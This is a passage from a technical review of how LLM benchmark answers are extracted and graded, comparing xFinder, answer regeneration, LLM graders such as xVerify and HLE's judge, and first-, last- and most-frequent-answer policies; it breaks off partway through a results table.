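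A misread answer often has no effect on the score. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer was C, and the model wrote that A was not the answer before choosing D. The OpenCompass rules extracted A. Since A and D are both wrong, the response was still correctly marked wrong. The OpenCompass rules marked 88.7% of responses correctly, and xFinder-Llama marked 97.6% correctly. xFinder-Llama's advantage in scoring is therefore about 9 percentage points, less than half its advantage in extraction.

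#### Two versions, two scores

Yu and colleagues also used xFinder to score ten models on 14 tasks. Their results for MultiArith, a set of 180 simple arithmetic problems, show that two LLM extractors can disagree a good deal even when trained on the same data. Scores are in percent.

| Tested model | lm-evaluation-harness rules | xFinder-Qwen | xFinder-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B-Chat | 36.7 | 45.6 | 59.4 |
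| InternLM2-7B-Chat | 67.8 | 70.0 | 81.7 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

All three extractors agree on the two strongest models, but for InternLM2-1.8B-Chat the two versions of xFinder differ by almost 14 points, or 25 problems. Yu and colleagues call xFinder's results stable because its versions rank the tested models in a fairly consistent order, but the scores are less stable than that implies. Without human labels for these responses, there is no way to tell which version was right. The larger one may be better at finding answers in messy text, or it may have solved some of the problems itself, since the model it is based on can solve nearly all of them.

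#### Cost and repeatability

Using a second model as the extractor need not be expensive if the model is small. Yu and colleagues report that xFinder-Qwen cost $0.02 for 800 responses, 0.4% of what they paid for GPT-4. It took about 11 seconds per 200 responses on one high-end graphics processor.

xFinder also addresses part of the complaint about reproducibility, because it is published and an evaluator can keep a fixed copy. Readers still have to run it on labelled responses to find out where it fails.

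### Agreement with human readers

The developers of an extractor choose its labelling rules and test data, so an outside test is more informative. Molfese and colleagues ran one using the 1,000 responses that their annotators labelled by hand. Five models each answered 50 questions from MMLU-Redux, a hand-checked subset of MMLU, under four styles of prompt. The researchers measured how closely text rules and two versions of xFinder agreed with the human labels.

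They used Cohen's kappa, which is defined as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The results for prompts that ask the model to reason before answering, multiplied by 100, were:

| Comparison with human labels | Kappa × 100 |
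|---|---|
| Text rules | 84.3 |
| xFinder-Llama | 89.7 |
| xFinder-Qwen | 90.3 |
| Another person | 97.0 |

If the four option letters are about equally common, chance agreement is 25%. These numbers then mean that text rules disagree with the human label on about 12 responses in 100, xFinder-Llama on about 8, and a second person on about 2.

The trained extractors did better than text rules on free-form reasoning, but they closed less than half of the gap between those rules and human agreement. The 8% error rate is also higher than the 4.5% that Yu and colleagues measured for xFinder-Llama on letter questions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but lower accuracy is unsurprising on responses that the developers did not collect.

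Molfese and colleagues describe xFinder-Llama as the best extractor in every setting, but xFinder-Qwen is 0.6 ahead here. That difference is too small to rank the two with only 250 responses per prompt style.

The five tested models had only one to eight billion parameters. Larger models may follow formatting instructions more closely, which would help text rules and narrow the gap. Long responses could be a problem for xFinder because Yu and colleagues limited its training texts to 2,048 tokens, half of what Jo and colleagues allowed their reasoning models for the response alone. Using xFinder on current reasoning models would probably require cutting out most of the reasoning first or training a new version on longer texts.

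## The case for doing without a separate extractor

Even a trained extractor misreads some responses, and several research teams have dropped the separate extractor. Some have the tested model restate its answer in a short form. Others give the whole response and the answer key to a grader model, which decides whether the response is correct.

### Asking the tested model to restate its answer

Restating goes back to early work on step-by-step reasoning. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, raised a GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% by adding "Let's think step by step" after each question. Earlier chain-of-thought prompts had included worked examples that ended in a fixed phrase, which the model could copy. The new prompt had no examples, so the reasoning could end in any form. The researchers therefore called the model twice:

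1. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step". The model writes out its reasoning.
2. The second prompt repeats all of this and adds the start of a sentence, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence.

They still needed a text rule to take the first number or letter from the completion, but the rule had much less text to search.

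The wording of the second prompt can affect the score. Kojima and colleagues tried replacing the sentences they had written for each answer format with "The answer is". The step-by-step score hardly changed on GSM8K, at 40.5%, but fell from 67.5% to 61.8% on a set of questions about dates and rose from 69.6% to 74.7% on a set of easy arithmetic problems.

Jo and colleagues adapted the idea to models that reason at length and called it Answer Regeneration. The evaluator turns off the model's reasoning mode for a second call and sends the model its original prompt and full response, including the reasoning, followed by "Answer:". For multiple-choice questions, the program compares the probabilities of the options, much as the older letter method does, but after the model has worked through the problem. For other questions, the model writes a short answer, and a simple rule removes any leftover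 formatting.

The main attraction is that nobody has to write new text patterns for each model and benchmark. The second call also processes the whole response, so it can account for an answer that the model later withdrew. Jo and colleagues add that patterns often fail on questions that ask which option is *not* correct. While working through such a question, a model may write "the correct answer is B" about an option it is ruling out, and a pattern can match that phrase.

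On MMLU, restating beat the best text rule for all five models they tested. Scores are in percent.

| Tested model | Best text rule | Restated answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 87.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8 | 85.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 83.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8 | 68.8 | 4.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 80.7 | 3.1 |

The comparison favors the text rules because it uses the highest-scoring of five rules for each model. On MMLU-Pro, restating beat the best rule by 0.3 to 8.1 points. On GSM8K, restating did better for four models, but for Qwen3-8B a text rule scored 91.9% and restating 91.1%.

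Restating might score higher because the second call gives the model another attempt at the question, not because it recovers the intended answer more often. Jo and colleagues therefore took 300 MMLU responses on which the two methods disagreed and labelled by hand the answer that each response gave. The restated answer matched the human label far more often than the rule's answer did. This is the best evidence for the method, although the reported results exclude responses that gave no definite answer or named several options, where a second call could most easily produce an answer that the response never gave.

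A similar check on GSM8K was less impressive. Where the methods disagreed, the restated answer was correct in 16.3% of cases and the rule's answer in 6.1%, so neither was correct in more than three-quarters of them.

Most of the method's extra computation comes from running the model a second time on a prompt that contains the entire first response. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss small variations in format, such as when the model puts its probability on "\*\*A\*\*" instead of "A". More seriously, they admit that the restated answer can differ from the one written in the response. They see the final answering step as part of what a benchmark should test, so they recommend using the tested model for it, even though smaller models gave similar scores.

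A second call can add more reasoning of its own when the model may write freely than when it must complete a fixed phrase. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed all the original reasoning and asked models for answers to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46.3% when it could continue freely, because it could work the problems out again. It scored 0% when it had to complete a fixed phrase such as "Thus, the answer is". With the original reasoning in place, the two forms of call gave nearly the same accuracy.

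This supports using a short prompt like "Answer:", at least for hard mathematics. The protection is weaker for multiple choice, where comparing probabilities always produces an option and the model may know the right one without working it out. In Jo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% on MMLU from probabilities alone, with no reasoning.

### Grading the whole response

Even when a rule finds the model's answer, the comparison with the key can fail. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured extraction and comparison failures separately in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They asked 36 open models to end each response with "Final answer:" and scored the responses with text rules and standard matching programs. For Llama-3 70B on mathematics, the score was 30.4 points too low, and 29.0 of those points came from responses in which the rule found no answer. For Gemma-3 27B on questions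 about a passage of text, the score was 28.7 points too low. The rule almost always found an answer there, but the matching step failed, often because the model had added extra words to a correct answer.

A grader handles both steps at once. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, describe the task with the formula

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

Here q is the question, r the response and a the answer key. The function ε picks out the final answer, and ψ returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the key and 0 otherwise. In a two-step method, ε is the extractor and ψ is usually an ordinary program, while a grader computes E directly.

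The grader for SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, is an influential example. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a ChatGPT model was given the response and the answer key and chose one of three grades. The paper illustrates the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, for which the key is Wout Weghorst.

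| Grade | Meaning | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | gives the full key and does not contradict it | names Weghorst and the minutes of his goals |
| Incorrect | contradicts the key, even tentatively | names Weghorst but thinks van Dijk scored too |
| Not attempted | does not give the full key or contradict it | admits to not knowing |

The second example shows why a grader can be useful. An extractor that had to return one name might well return "Wout Weghorst", and the response would wrongly count as correct.

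In an informal check, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two. But when they had a person answer 1,000 of the questions to test the questions' quality, the grader marked 56 answers incorrect, and 15 of those were correct. Those 15 were only 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the answers it marked incorrect, so a grader's errors can matter a good deal when a model is nearly always right.

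Newer models also write longer responses to the same short questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, ran the existing grader ten times on each response at a setting that makes its output more random. The grader gave inconsistent grades to some responses that added information, corrected an assumption in the question or gave an approximately correct number. This setting exaggerates how often grades would vary in normal use, but it is a good way to find borderline cases, which the paper used to improve the grading instructions.

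### Extracting and grading in one call

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, about a quarter of them multiple choice. Its prompt tells the tested model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence level. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, then have OpenAI's o3-mini read the response and fill in four fields:

1. the final answer extracted from the response, or "None" if it contains no exact final answer
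2. an explanation of whether that answer matches the key
3. "yes" or "no" for correct or incorrect
4. the confidence level that the tested model gave

Under its instructions, o3-mini must not solve the problem or argue for a different answer. In a sample judgement, it uses a trigonometric identity to show that two very different-looking expressions are equal. A character-by-character comparison would have marked that response wrong.

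For numerical answers, the prompt allows "a small margin of error" but doesn't say how small. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's two makers, warns on its results page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), that another judge or prompt could give slightly different results in such cases, and asks evaluators to document what they used. Slight differences mattered when the benchmark was new because scores were so low. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and a judge that accepted one in a hundred wrong answers would have accounted for about one percentage point of that score.

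When one model both extracts and grades, it sees the key while it looks for the answer, unlike a separate extractor. The HLE prompt lists the extracted answer before the key, but o3-mini receives the entire prompt before it writes anything. Suppose it graded the pencil response from earlier, in which the model proposed 168, withdrew it and settled on 138. If the key were 168, the response would be wrong, but the grader would find the words "the answer is 168" and might accept it.

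Errors are also harder to diagnose without a separate extractor. If a grader returns only "correct" for the pencil response, nobody can tell whether it misread the final answer as 168 or read 138 and wrongly accepted it. With a separate extractor, the evaluator could check the extracted answer. HLE's judge keeps much of this information by writing out the answer it found. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) is stricter and requires the grader to copy the answer word for word from the response, so that a program can check that the quoted words appear there. If the grader can't establish a single final answer, it returns "undetermined" and an empty quotation.

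A grader may also disregard the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct keys with incorrect ones and tested whether graders would still mark responses against the key they received. Reliability dropped sharply across many models because the graders relied on what they already knew about the question. Common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. This can matter in practice because real benchmarks contain some doubtful keys. In an audit of HLE's public questions, Phan and colleagues estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. An ordinary program that compares an extracted answer with the key applies the key consistently, even when the key is wrong.

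A separate extractor would not prevent grading errors caused by an incomplete answer key. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that relied on a key were too lenient on 5 of 624 answers and too strict on 66, mostly because the key left out acceptable answers.

### Models trained as graders

Some of xFinder's developers later worked on xVerify, which reads the whole response and decides whether it is correct. Chen and colleagues trained 14 versions, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on responses from 15 models. They tested these versions on questions from seven other benchmarks, and some of the responses came from models not used for the training data. People checked all the test labels. The smallest version judged 95.5% of responses correctly and the best one 96.7%, compared with 96.2% for GPT-4o with a grading prompt. The best text rules, from OpenCompass,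 reached 78.2% and covered only multiple choice and mathematics.

Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict did not help on this test. On an earlier set of about 6,000 responses, doing so had raised the cost from $13.09 to $20.15 for a gain of about half a point.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues went further and graded responses with an encoder, a type of language model that reads text but can't write it. Their encoder returns the probability that a response is correct. It has 210 million parameters and takes about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop processor. They trained it on about a million examples labelled by a much larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. The table gives the percentage of responses for which each method agreed with Nemotron's labels.

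| Type of question | Text rules | Text rules, then encoder if they find nothing | Encoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

Using the encoder only as a fallback saved computation but improved results little on the first two types of question. The text rules usually extracted something from those responses, so the encoder was never run on the ones they had parsed incorrectly or failed to match.

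Training made a large difference for small models. With a grading prompt, Qwen3-0.6B agreed with the labels on only 50.2% of MMLU responses, which is about chance. After training, it agreed on 94.3%. The encoder reached 98.5%, and the much larger Qwen3-14B, with no special training, reached 98.6%.

These results probably overstate the accuracy of the encoder and the trained Qwen3-0.6B somewhat, because Nemotron supplied both their training labels and the test labels. These two graders could have learned Nemotron's tendencies in borderline cases, while the untrained Qwen3-14B could not. Human annotators agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of a sample, so the advantage over text rules is real, but differences of a point or two between good graders mean little. This study and *xVerify* show that grading the whole response beats text rules. Neither included an LLM extractor followed by a comparison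 program, so they don't show whether grading the whole response also beats a good two-step method.

### How much depends on the grader

Jo and colleagues found that the choice of grader can completely change a score. They tested five models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with many accepted spellings and alternative names for each answer. They scored the responses with text matching, with xVerify and with the SimpleQA grading method, for which they used each of the five models in turn as the grader. These are the scores for the responses of Qwen3-32B:

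| Scoring method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| "Answer is" text rule | 42.7 |
| Restated answer, then text matching | 55.3 |
| Grader: Qwen3-32B | 3.1 |
| Grader: Qwen3-14B | 49.5 |
| Grader: Qwen3-8B | 49.4 |
| Grader: R1-Qwen3-8B | 47.6 |
| Grader: R1-Llama-8B | 93.9 |
| xVerify-8B | 0.0 |

Jo and colleagues attribute the extreme scores to bias in the graders. In 100 verdicts they checked by hand, Qwen3-32B had accepted only 8 of 51 correct responses and rejected all 49 wrong ones. R1-Llama-8B had the opposite bias, accepting 64 wrong responses in a separate sample of 100. Text matching on restated answers missed ten correct responses in its sample but accepted no wrong ones.

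The Qwen3-32B verdicts also show why simple agreement is a poor measure of a grader. They matched human judgement in 57 of 100 cases, but this is no better than chance. Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, is about −0.03 for these verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2024), another comparison of graders with people on TriviaQA, also reports Scott's pi.

Bias may not be the whole explanation. Three of the graders gave scores within two points of each other, and two of those three were smaller models from the same family as Qwen3-32B, which gave 3.1%. It seems unlikely that Qwen3-32B is so much worse at comparing names. The program may have failed to read some of its verdicts, which would itself be an extraction error. xVerify gave exactly 0.0% to four of the five tested models, yet Chen and colleagues report about 97% accuracy on short factual answers for versions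 of several sizes. A fault in the set-up would explain this better than poor judgement, though the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. Anyone who had used Qwen3-32B or xVerify here without checking its verdicts would have published a meaningless score.

Studies of other graders report much better results. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), researchers removed the options from multiple-choice questions and had graders compare the responses with the correct option. They then checked the graders against human marks on 800 responses from four leading models. Even the small model Qwen3-4B agreed with the human marks almost as well as people agreed with each other, and some larger models' agreement was within the human range.

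*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared three language-model graders with human verdicts on 1,288 answers to questions about a passage. The average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B, against 0.22 for exact text matching. The study found no sign that models favored their own answers. The graders did well on numbers and dates but less well on job titles, where it is harder to tell whether two descriptions mean the same thing. The human comparison excluded questions with incorrect answer keys, so the results do not cover the conflicts that caused problems in *Judging Against the Reference*.

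## Which answer counts when a response gives several

Text rules, LLM extractors and graders all need a policy for responses that name more than one answer. The best policy depends on why there are several. Suppose a question asks how many minutes a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 16:20. The key is 90. A tempting mistake is to subtract the clock times as if they were ordinary numbers, 1620 − 1450, which gives 170. Each of these invented responses contains two possible answers, but for a different reason:

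| Reason | Response | Intended answer | First answer | Last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "90 minutes, or possibly 170." | 90 or none | 90 | 170 |
| Self-correction | "The answer is 170. Wait, an hour has 60 minutes, so it's 90." | 90 | 170 | 90 |
| Text that runs on | "90. Next question: how many minutes are in three hours? 180." | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Option discussed on the way | "Subtracting the clock times would give 170, but the journey takes 90." | 90 | 170 | 90 |
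| Reasoning that contradicts the conclusion | "An hour plus half an hour makes 90 minutes. Answer: 80." | disputed | 90 | 80 |

A rule that scores only the first answer fails when the model corrects itself or discusses an option and then rejects it. A rule that scores only the last answer fails when the model keeps writing after it has answered. When a response contains hedges or contradictions, reasonable readers can disagree about whether it has an intended answer.

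### First or last

The first-answer rule suits text that should begin with the answer. Kojima and colleagues applied it to the short completions of their second prompt. If the model wrote "probably 375 and 376", they took 375.

When its prompts contained worked examples, one study took the first answer after the phrase "The answer is". If the phrase was missing, it took the last answer in the text. The choice between first and last therefore depended on where the answer was expected to appear.

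The last-answer rule suits models that reason before they answer. Jo and colleagues' broad rule for reasoning models takes the last match for "the answer is X", so a response that revises its answer is scored on the revised one. Taking the last number also gave the highest score in Verma's comparison of three rules on GSM8K.

Some extractors mix the two. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the last three non-empty lines of a response and then proceed as follows:

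1. If the text contains a phrase such as "we cannot determine", return "No answer!".
2. Otherwise, split the text at phrases such as "answer is" or "final answer:" and keep only the last block.
3. Return the first number, date or other suitable answer in that block, or "No answer!" if there is none.

Keeping the last block helps when a model states an answer twice, and taking the first match within that block avoids picking up remarks that follow the answer. The procedure still returns 170 for the self-correction in the table, because "The answer is" appears only once, before the correction. Step 1 can also discard a good answer. For example, it would turn "We cannot determine the route, but the answer is 90" into "No answer!".

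*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies language models from their one-word replies to requests such as "Name a landmark". Its program takes the first line that contains an answer, unless a correction beginning with something like "Wait" replaces it. This is close to how a person would read the reply. The rule probably works because the replies are short (the program discards any with more than 15 words). In long reasoning, a model may write "Wait" many times without withdrawing anything.

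An LLM extractor can follow an instruction based on meaning instead of position, such as to ignore answers that the model withdrew, but the evaluator still has to choose the instruction. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) asked its extractor, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for the answer in the `\boxed{}` format or, if there was none, for the "most likely and final numerical result". The most likely result is usually also the final one, but in the train response that runs on, the most likely answer is 90 and the final number is 180.

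### The most frequent answer

A third policy is to take the answer that appears most often. *Learning how to Forget* (Seeger, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it for tasks in which the model sorts a piece of text into a numbered category. In one of its examples, the correct category was 61. The model first answered 61, then invented new requests and gave each a category number. Because 57 appeared twice and 61 only once, the response was scored as wrong.

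Counting does little to help with short responses. If a model names two answers once each, they tie, and both Seeger and colleagues and Hammoud and colleagues break ties in favor of the earlier answer. This gives the same result as a first-answer rule, so it also fails when the model corrects itself.

Hammoud and colleagues count answers in a more ambitious way. They argue that the last answer may not be the best guide to what a reasoning model can conclude, and they collect further answers from the same model:

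1. The model reasons about a problem and gives an answer.
2. A program splits the reasoning at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm".
3. The model starts again from the end of each piece and writes a new ending.
4. The LLM extractor finds the answer in each ending, and the most frequent answer counts.

In one case the original response ended with the wrong answer, 50, but the most frequent answer across the new endings was the correct one, 96. Across seven open models, taking the most frequent answer raised accuracy by up to 13 points on the 2024 AIME competition and up to 10 points on the 2025 competition. Each year has only 30 problems, so the largest gains were about four problems in 2024 and three in 2025.

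The comparison also gives the voting method far more computation, because the baseline is a single response and the vote uses a new ending for every piece of the reasoning. Each call to the model has its own limit of 8,192 new tokens, so an ending that starts partway through has more room to finish than the original response had. Some of the gain could come from that extra room.

Either way, this is a method for getting better answers from a model, not a rule for reading a response. The original response's intended answer was 50. Treating 96 as its answer would give false credit, because 96 came from text the model wrote later.

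The new endings often settled quickly on one answer when a model had solved the problem, but often switched among many when it had got the problem wrong. Hammoud and colleagues suggest using this spread to flag doubtful answers.

### What hedging earns

The strictest policy is to accept no answer when a response gives several. In their definition for xFinder, Yu and colleagues apply this policy when the response contains no reasoning that could show which answer is final, so "90 minutes, or possibly 170" has no valid answer.

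These policies reward hedging very differently. Suppose a model assigns accurate probabilities of 60% to answer B and 40% to answer C, and outputs "B, or possibly C". The table shows the expected credit for this response under each policy.

| Policy | Expected credit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First answer counts | P(B) | 0.6 |
| Last answer counts | P(C) | 0.4 |
| Any correct answer counts | P(B) + P(C) | 1.0 |
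| Several answers make the response invalid | 0 | 0.0 |

If the model had simply written "B", its expected score would have been 0.6 under all four policies. Hedging therefore raises the expected score by 0.4 when any correct answer counts and lowers it by 0.6 when several answers make a response invalid. Under the first-answer rule, hedging makes no difference as long as the preferred answer comes first. Under the last-answer rule, it lowers the expected score by 0.2, but only because of the word order, since "Possibly C, but more likely B" would earn 0.6.

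People usually name the likelier option first, and if models do the same, a last-answer rule will unintentionally penalise hedging. Rejecting any response that gives several answers penalises hedging deliberately, which makes sense if a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can commit to an answer. SimpleQA's grader is similarly strict about responses that contradict the key, even tentatively. But rejection gives no credit to "almost certainly B, though I can't completely rule out C", which most readers would take as B.

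As the calculation shows, the first-answer rule neither rewards nor penalizes a hedge in the usual order, but it gives no credit for self-correction. If a model writes "The answer is 170. Wait, an hour has 60 minutes, so it's 90", it gets no credit under the first-answer rule and full credit under the last-answer rule. Under the first-answer rule, a model that checks its work and finds a mistake would score no better than one that never checked. This is a serious drawback for a benchmark of reasoning, because checking is part of the purpose of a longer response.

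A more basic problem with counting any correct answer is that the program has to know the answer key before it can decide which part of the response matters, so this isn't an extraction rule. Seeger and colleagues call such measures "not realizable" and show how a model can get credit without knowing the answer. On one question that accepted Massachusetts, the model listed dozens of US states and territories, beginning with California, and got full credit because Massachusetts was in the list. Under a first-answer rule, the program would have extracted California and marked the response wrong.

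### First, last and most frequent compared

Seeger and colleagues also scored responses under all of these policies except rejection, so their results directly measure how much the choice can matter. Their main subject is sparse attention, a way of running a model on very long texts by keeping in memory only part of what it has processed. They compared two versions of the small open model Qwen3-4B, one trained under the memory limit it would face in the test and the other trained with its full memory.

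The first version learned to give a short answer and stop. The second could also do this with its full memory, but under the memory limit it usually failed to stop. It often gave an answer and then filled the rest of its 128 tokens with invented questions, copied documents or repeated words. The comparison therefore mainly tests output that continues after an answer.

To apply the policies, a program first guesses the type of answer from the question, such as a date for "when" or a person for "who". It then uses a standard language-processing tool to list every phrase of that type in the response, and picks the first, the last or the most frequent one.

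Extracting the first, last or most frequent answer can miss one that the response explicitly labels as its answer. In one worked example, the question asks when a film came out. The response mentions the start of filming in March 2015, a trailer and a festival premiere, then gives "Answer: October 21, 2016" and notes that a sequel followed in 2018. The first-answer rule returns March 2015, and the last-answer rule returns 2018. Each date appears once, so the most-frequent rule also returns March 2015.

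These are the scores, in percent, on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with one of the memory methods:

| Policy | Version that stops | Version that runs on |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 37.3 | 35.0 |
| Most frequent answer | 37.3 | 22.8 |
| Last answer | 36.7 | 10.0 |
| Any correct answer | 42.5 | 53.5 |

The first-answer and last-answer rules gave scores 25 points apart for the version that runs on, but less than a point apart for the version that stops. The same pattern held on all four question sets and with all three memory methods in the comparison. For the version that runs on, scores were 13.5 to 39.7 points lower under the last-answer rule than under the first-answer rule, and scores under the most-frequent rule always fell in between. For the version that stops, the gap was never more than 0.7 points.

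When any correct answer counts, the version that runs on scores 11 points higher on Natural Questions, because a longer response has more chances to include the key. On PopQA, however, that version scores lower under this policy than when only the first answer counts. That should be impossible, since a first answer that matches the key also counts as a match anywhere in the response. There may be an error in the PopQA figures, so the other scores for this policy need some caution too.

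A simpler way to handle text that runs on is to keep only the first line. With the same memory method, this worked on PopQA, where the version that runs on scored 38.8%, against 37.7% under the more elaborate first-answer rule. On Natural Questions, it scored only 4.0% under the first-line rule, against 35.0% under the first-answer rule. This may be because the model put several answers on one line, as it did with its list of states in the Massachusetts response. Keeping only the last line never scored above 1.2% on any set.

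The difference between the first-answer and last-answer scores has a simple form:

Acc(first) − Acc(last) = (share of items where only the first answer is correct) − (share where only the last answer is correct)

When a model keeps generating text after a correct answer, it adds to the share of responses where only the first answer is correct, and successful self-correction adds to the share where only the last one is. These effects can cancel, so equal scores from first-answer and last-answer extraction don't show that the two rules agree on individual responses.

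Seeger and colleagues' experiment mostly concerns the first of those shares. The questions called for short factual answers, and the model that kept going past its answer was producing nonsense rather than reconsidering. On a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, the difference could easily have the opposite sign. The experiment also used fixed rules to extract answers and did not test an LLM extractor. One that recognised where the real answer ended might lose far fewer points on the same responses, whichever answer it was instructed to prefer.

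The last-answer rule is probably the better of the two simple choices for a model that reasons first and stops properly. If a model tends to keep writing after it has answered, the first-answer rule is much safer, provided that the response begins with the answer. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of model they are testing can't safely choose either rule in advance.

### Responses that contradict themselves

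A position rule returns an answer even when a response contradicts itself. Molfese and colleagues instead told their annotators to mark a response as having no valid answer if it presented several options as correct, or if its reasoning supported one option but its conclusion gave another.

One question asked what can happen when light waves interfere. The options were that they reinforce each other (A), that they cancel out (B), that either can happen (C) and that neither can (D). The model explained that light waves can build up or cancel each other out, which supports C, but then answered A.

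Another response went through four statements about the function f(x) = x³ + 2x² − 9x − 18 and declared each of them to be the correct answer. The annotators rejected it, but xFinder returned A. Statement A is true, because the function factorises into (x + 2)(x + 3)(x − 3) and so has three real solutions, and the response would therefore have received false credit. A last-answer rule would have returned D and marked the response wrong, but only because the true statement happened not to be last.

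Molfese and colleagues found that xFinder's main failure was to return an option where the annotators saw no valid answer. To test this on a larger scale, they built MMLU-Adversarial from the 5,700 questions in MMLU-Redux. It has two parts:

- **Inconsistent reasoning:** Gemini-1.5-Flash took a real response and changed the stated answer but left the reasoning alone. In one example, the response now names "a smear" as the recommended amount of toothpaste and then explains why dentists recommend a pea-sized amount.
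- **Multiple answers:** a model wrote a persuasive case for one option and, separately, a persuasive case for another. The researchers joined the two texts into a single response.

An extractor passes only if it returns "[No valid answer]". The table gives the percentage of responses on which each version of xFinder did so.

| Extractor | Inconsistent reasoning | Multiple answers |
|---|---|---|
| xFinder-Llama | 1.3 | 3.3 |
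| xFinder-Qwen | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Both versions of xFinder almost always picked an option on this test, so they rarely detected invalid responses. Molfese and colleagues argue that detecting such responses would help justify the extra cost of an LLM extractor over a text rule.

However, the result for inconsistent reasoning partly reflects a disagreement about conventions. Yu and colleagues' definition accepts the answer that follows the reasoning, even if the reasoning doesn't support it. If a response argues for Europe and then ends with "Answer: B. Africa", an extractor that returns B is following that definition. There is a good case for this convention, since most benchmarks score answers and not arguments, and a student who works out the right answer but writes down the wrong letter usually loses the mark. Judging whether the reasoning supports the answer is also a much harder task for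 an extractor than copying the answer.

The result for multiple answers is harder to excuse. Those responses endorse two different options and withdraw neither, so picking one is arbitrary.

Such responses are uncommon in practice. Among the 1,000 natural responses that the annotators read, 23 contained conflicting answers, and the number depended on the prompt:

| Prompt | Conflicting answers, out of 250 |
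|---|---|
| Question and options only | 5 |
| Reason first, then answer | 11 |
| Answer in a fixed format | 3 |
| Worked examples | 4 |

An extractor that missed every conflict between answers could add at most 2.3 points of false credit overall, or 4.4 points when the prompt asks for reasoning. The real effect would be smaller because some of the options it returned would be wrong and earn no credit. An extractor that fails almost completely on MMLU-Adversarial would therefore cause only a modest error on an ordinary benchmark, although a few points can still matter when two models have similar scores.

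These rates are rough, because with only 11 cases in 250, the true rate for reasoning prompts could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 8%. The five models were small and were limited to 512 tokens per response. Larger models may contradict themselves less often, but longer responses give a model more opportunities to do so.

The 23 responses also don't set an upper limit on how often first-answer and last-answer rules can disagree, because the annotators counted only conflicts they could not resolve. If a model wrote 170 and then corrected it to 90, they would have recorded 90, but a first-answer rule would have returned 170.

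## Whether the extractor reads the answer or supplies it

Some responses contain no answer. Annotators for Molfese and colleagues read 1,000 responses, of which 15 ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, 6 were refusals, and 12 did not engage with the question or its options. An extractor should return "no valid answer" for these, but an LLM extractor that sees the question may return its own answer instead.

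One of these responses answered a question about the probability that, when two people each pick an integer from 1 to 10, neither number is the square of the other. The model calculated 0.91 and pointed out that this wasn't among the options, which were 0.64, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.95. The correct answer is 0.95. An extractor that solved the problem itself would return 0.95, and so would one that picked the option closest to 0.91. The response would get false credit in both cases.

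Evaluators give their extractors very different instructions for such cases. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect models that accept images and text, uses GPT-4o mini to infer the most likely intended answer when a response contains no clear option letter. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which presents a collection of science and mathematics training texts, tells its extractor not to solve the question or even think about what the correct answer should be.

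An extractor that supplies answers can distort results even when a question has no answer key. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies coordination games, and one of its prompts asks a model to name a character trait. In a sample response, the model wavers between "bravery" and "kindness" and never picks one. If the extractor picked a trait in such cases, and tended to pick the same one, the tested models would seem to agree more than they do. The extraction prompt therefore allows the extractor to return "invalid".

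### Responses that list every option

Molfese and colleagues noticed that xFinder sometimes named an option for responses that had run out of tokens. To find out whether it was answering the questions itself, they wrote artificial responses that listed all the options without choosing one:

- **Template A** lists the options, says that the correct one is "quite straightforward to identify in", and breaks off.
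- **Template B** does the same in slightly different words.
- **Template C** consists of "The correct option is:" followed by all the options.

The only correct output is "[No valid answer]". The table shows xFinder's results on MMLU-Redux, in percent. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the share of all these responses that would have earned false credit.

| Extractor | Template | Named an option | Named options that matched the key | False credit |
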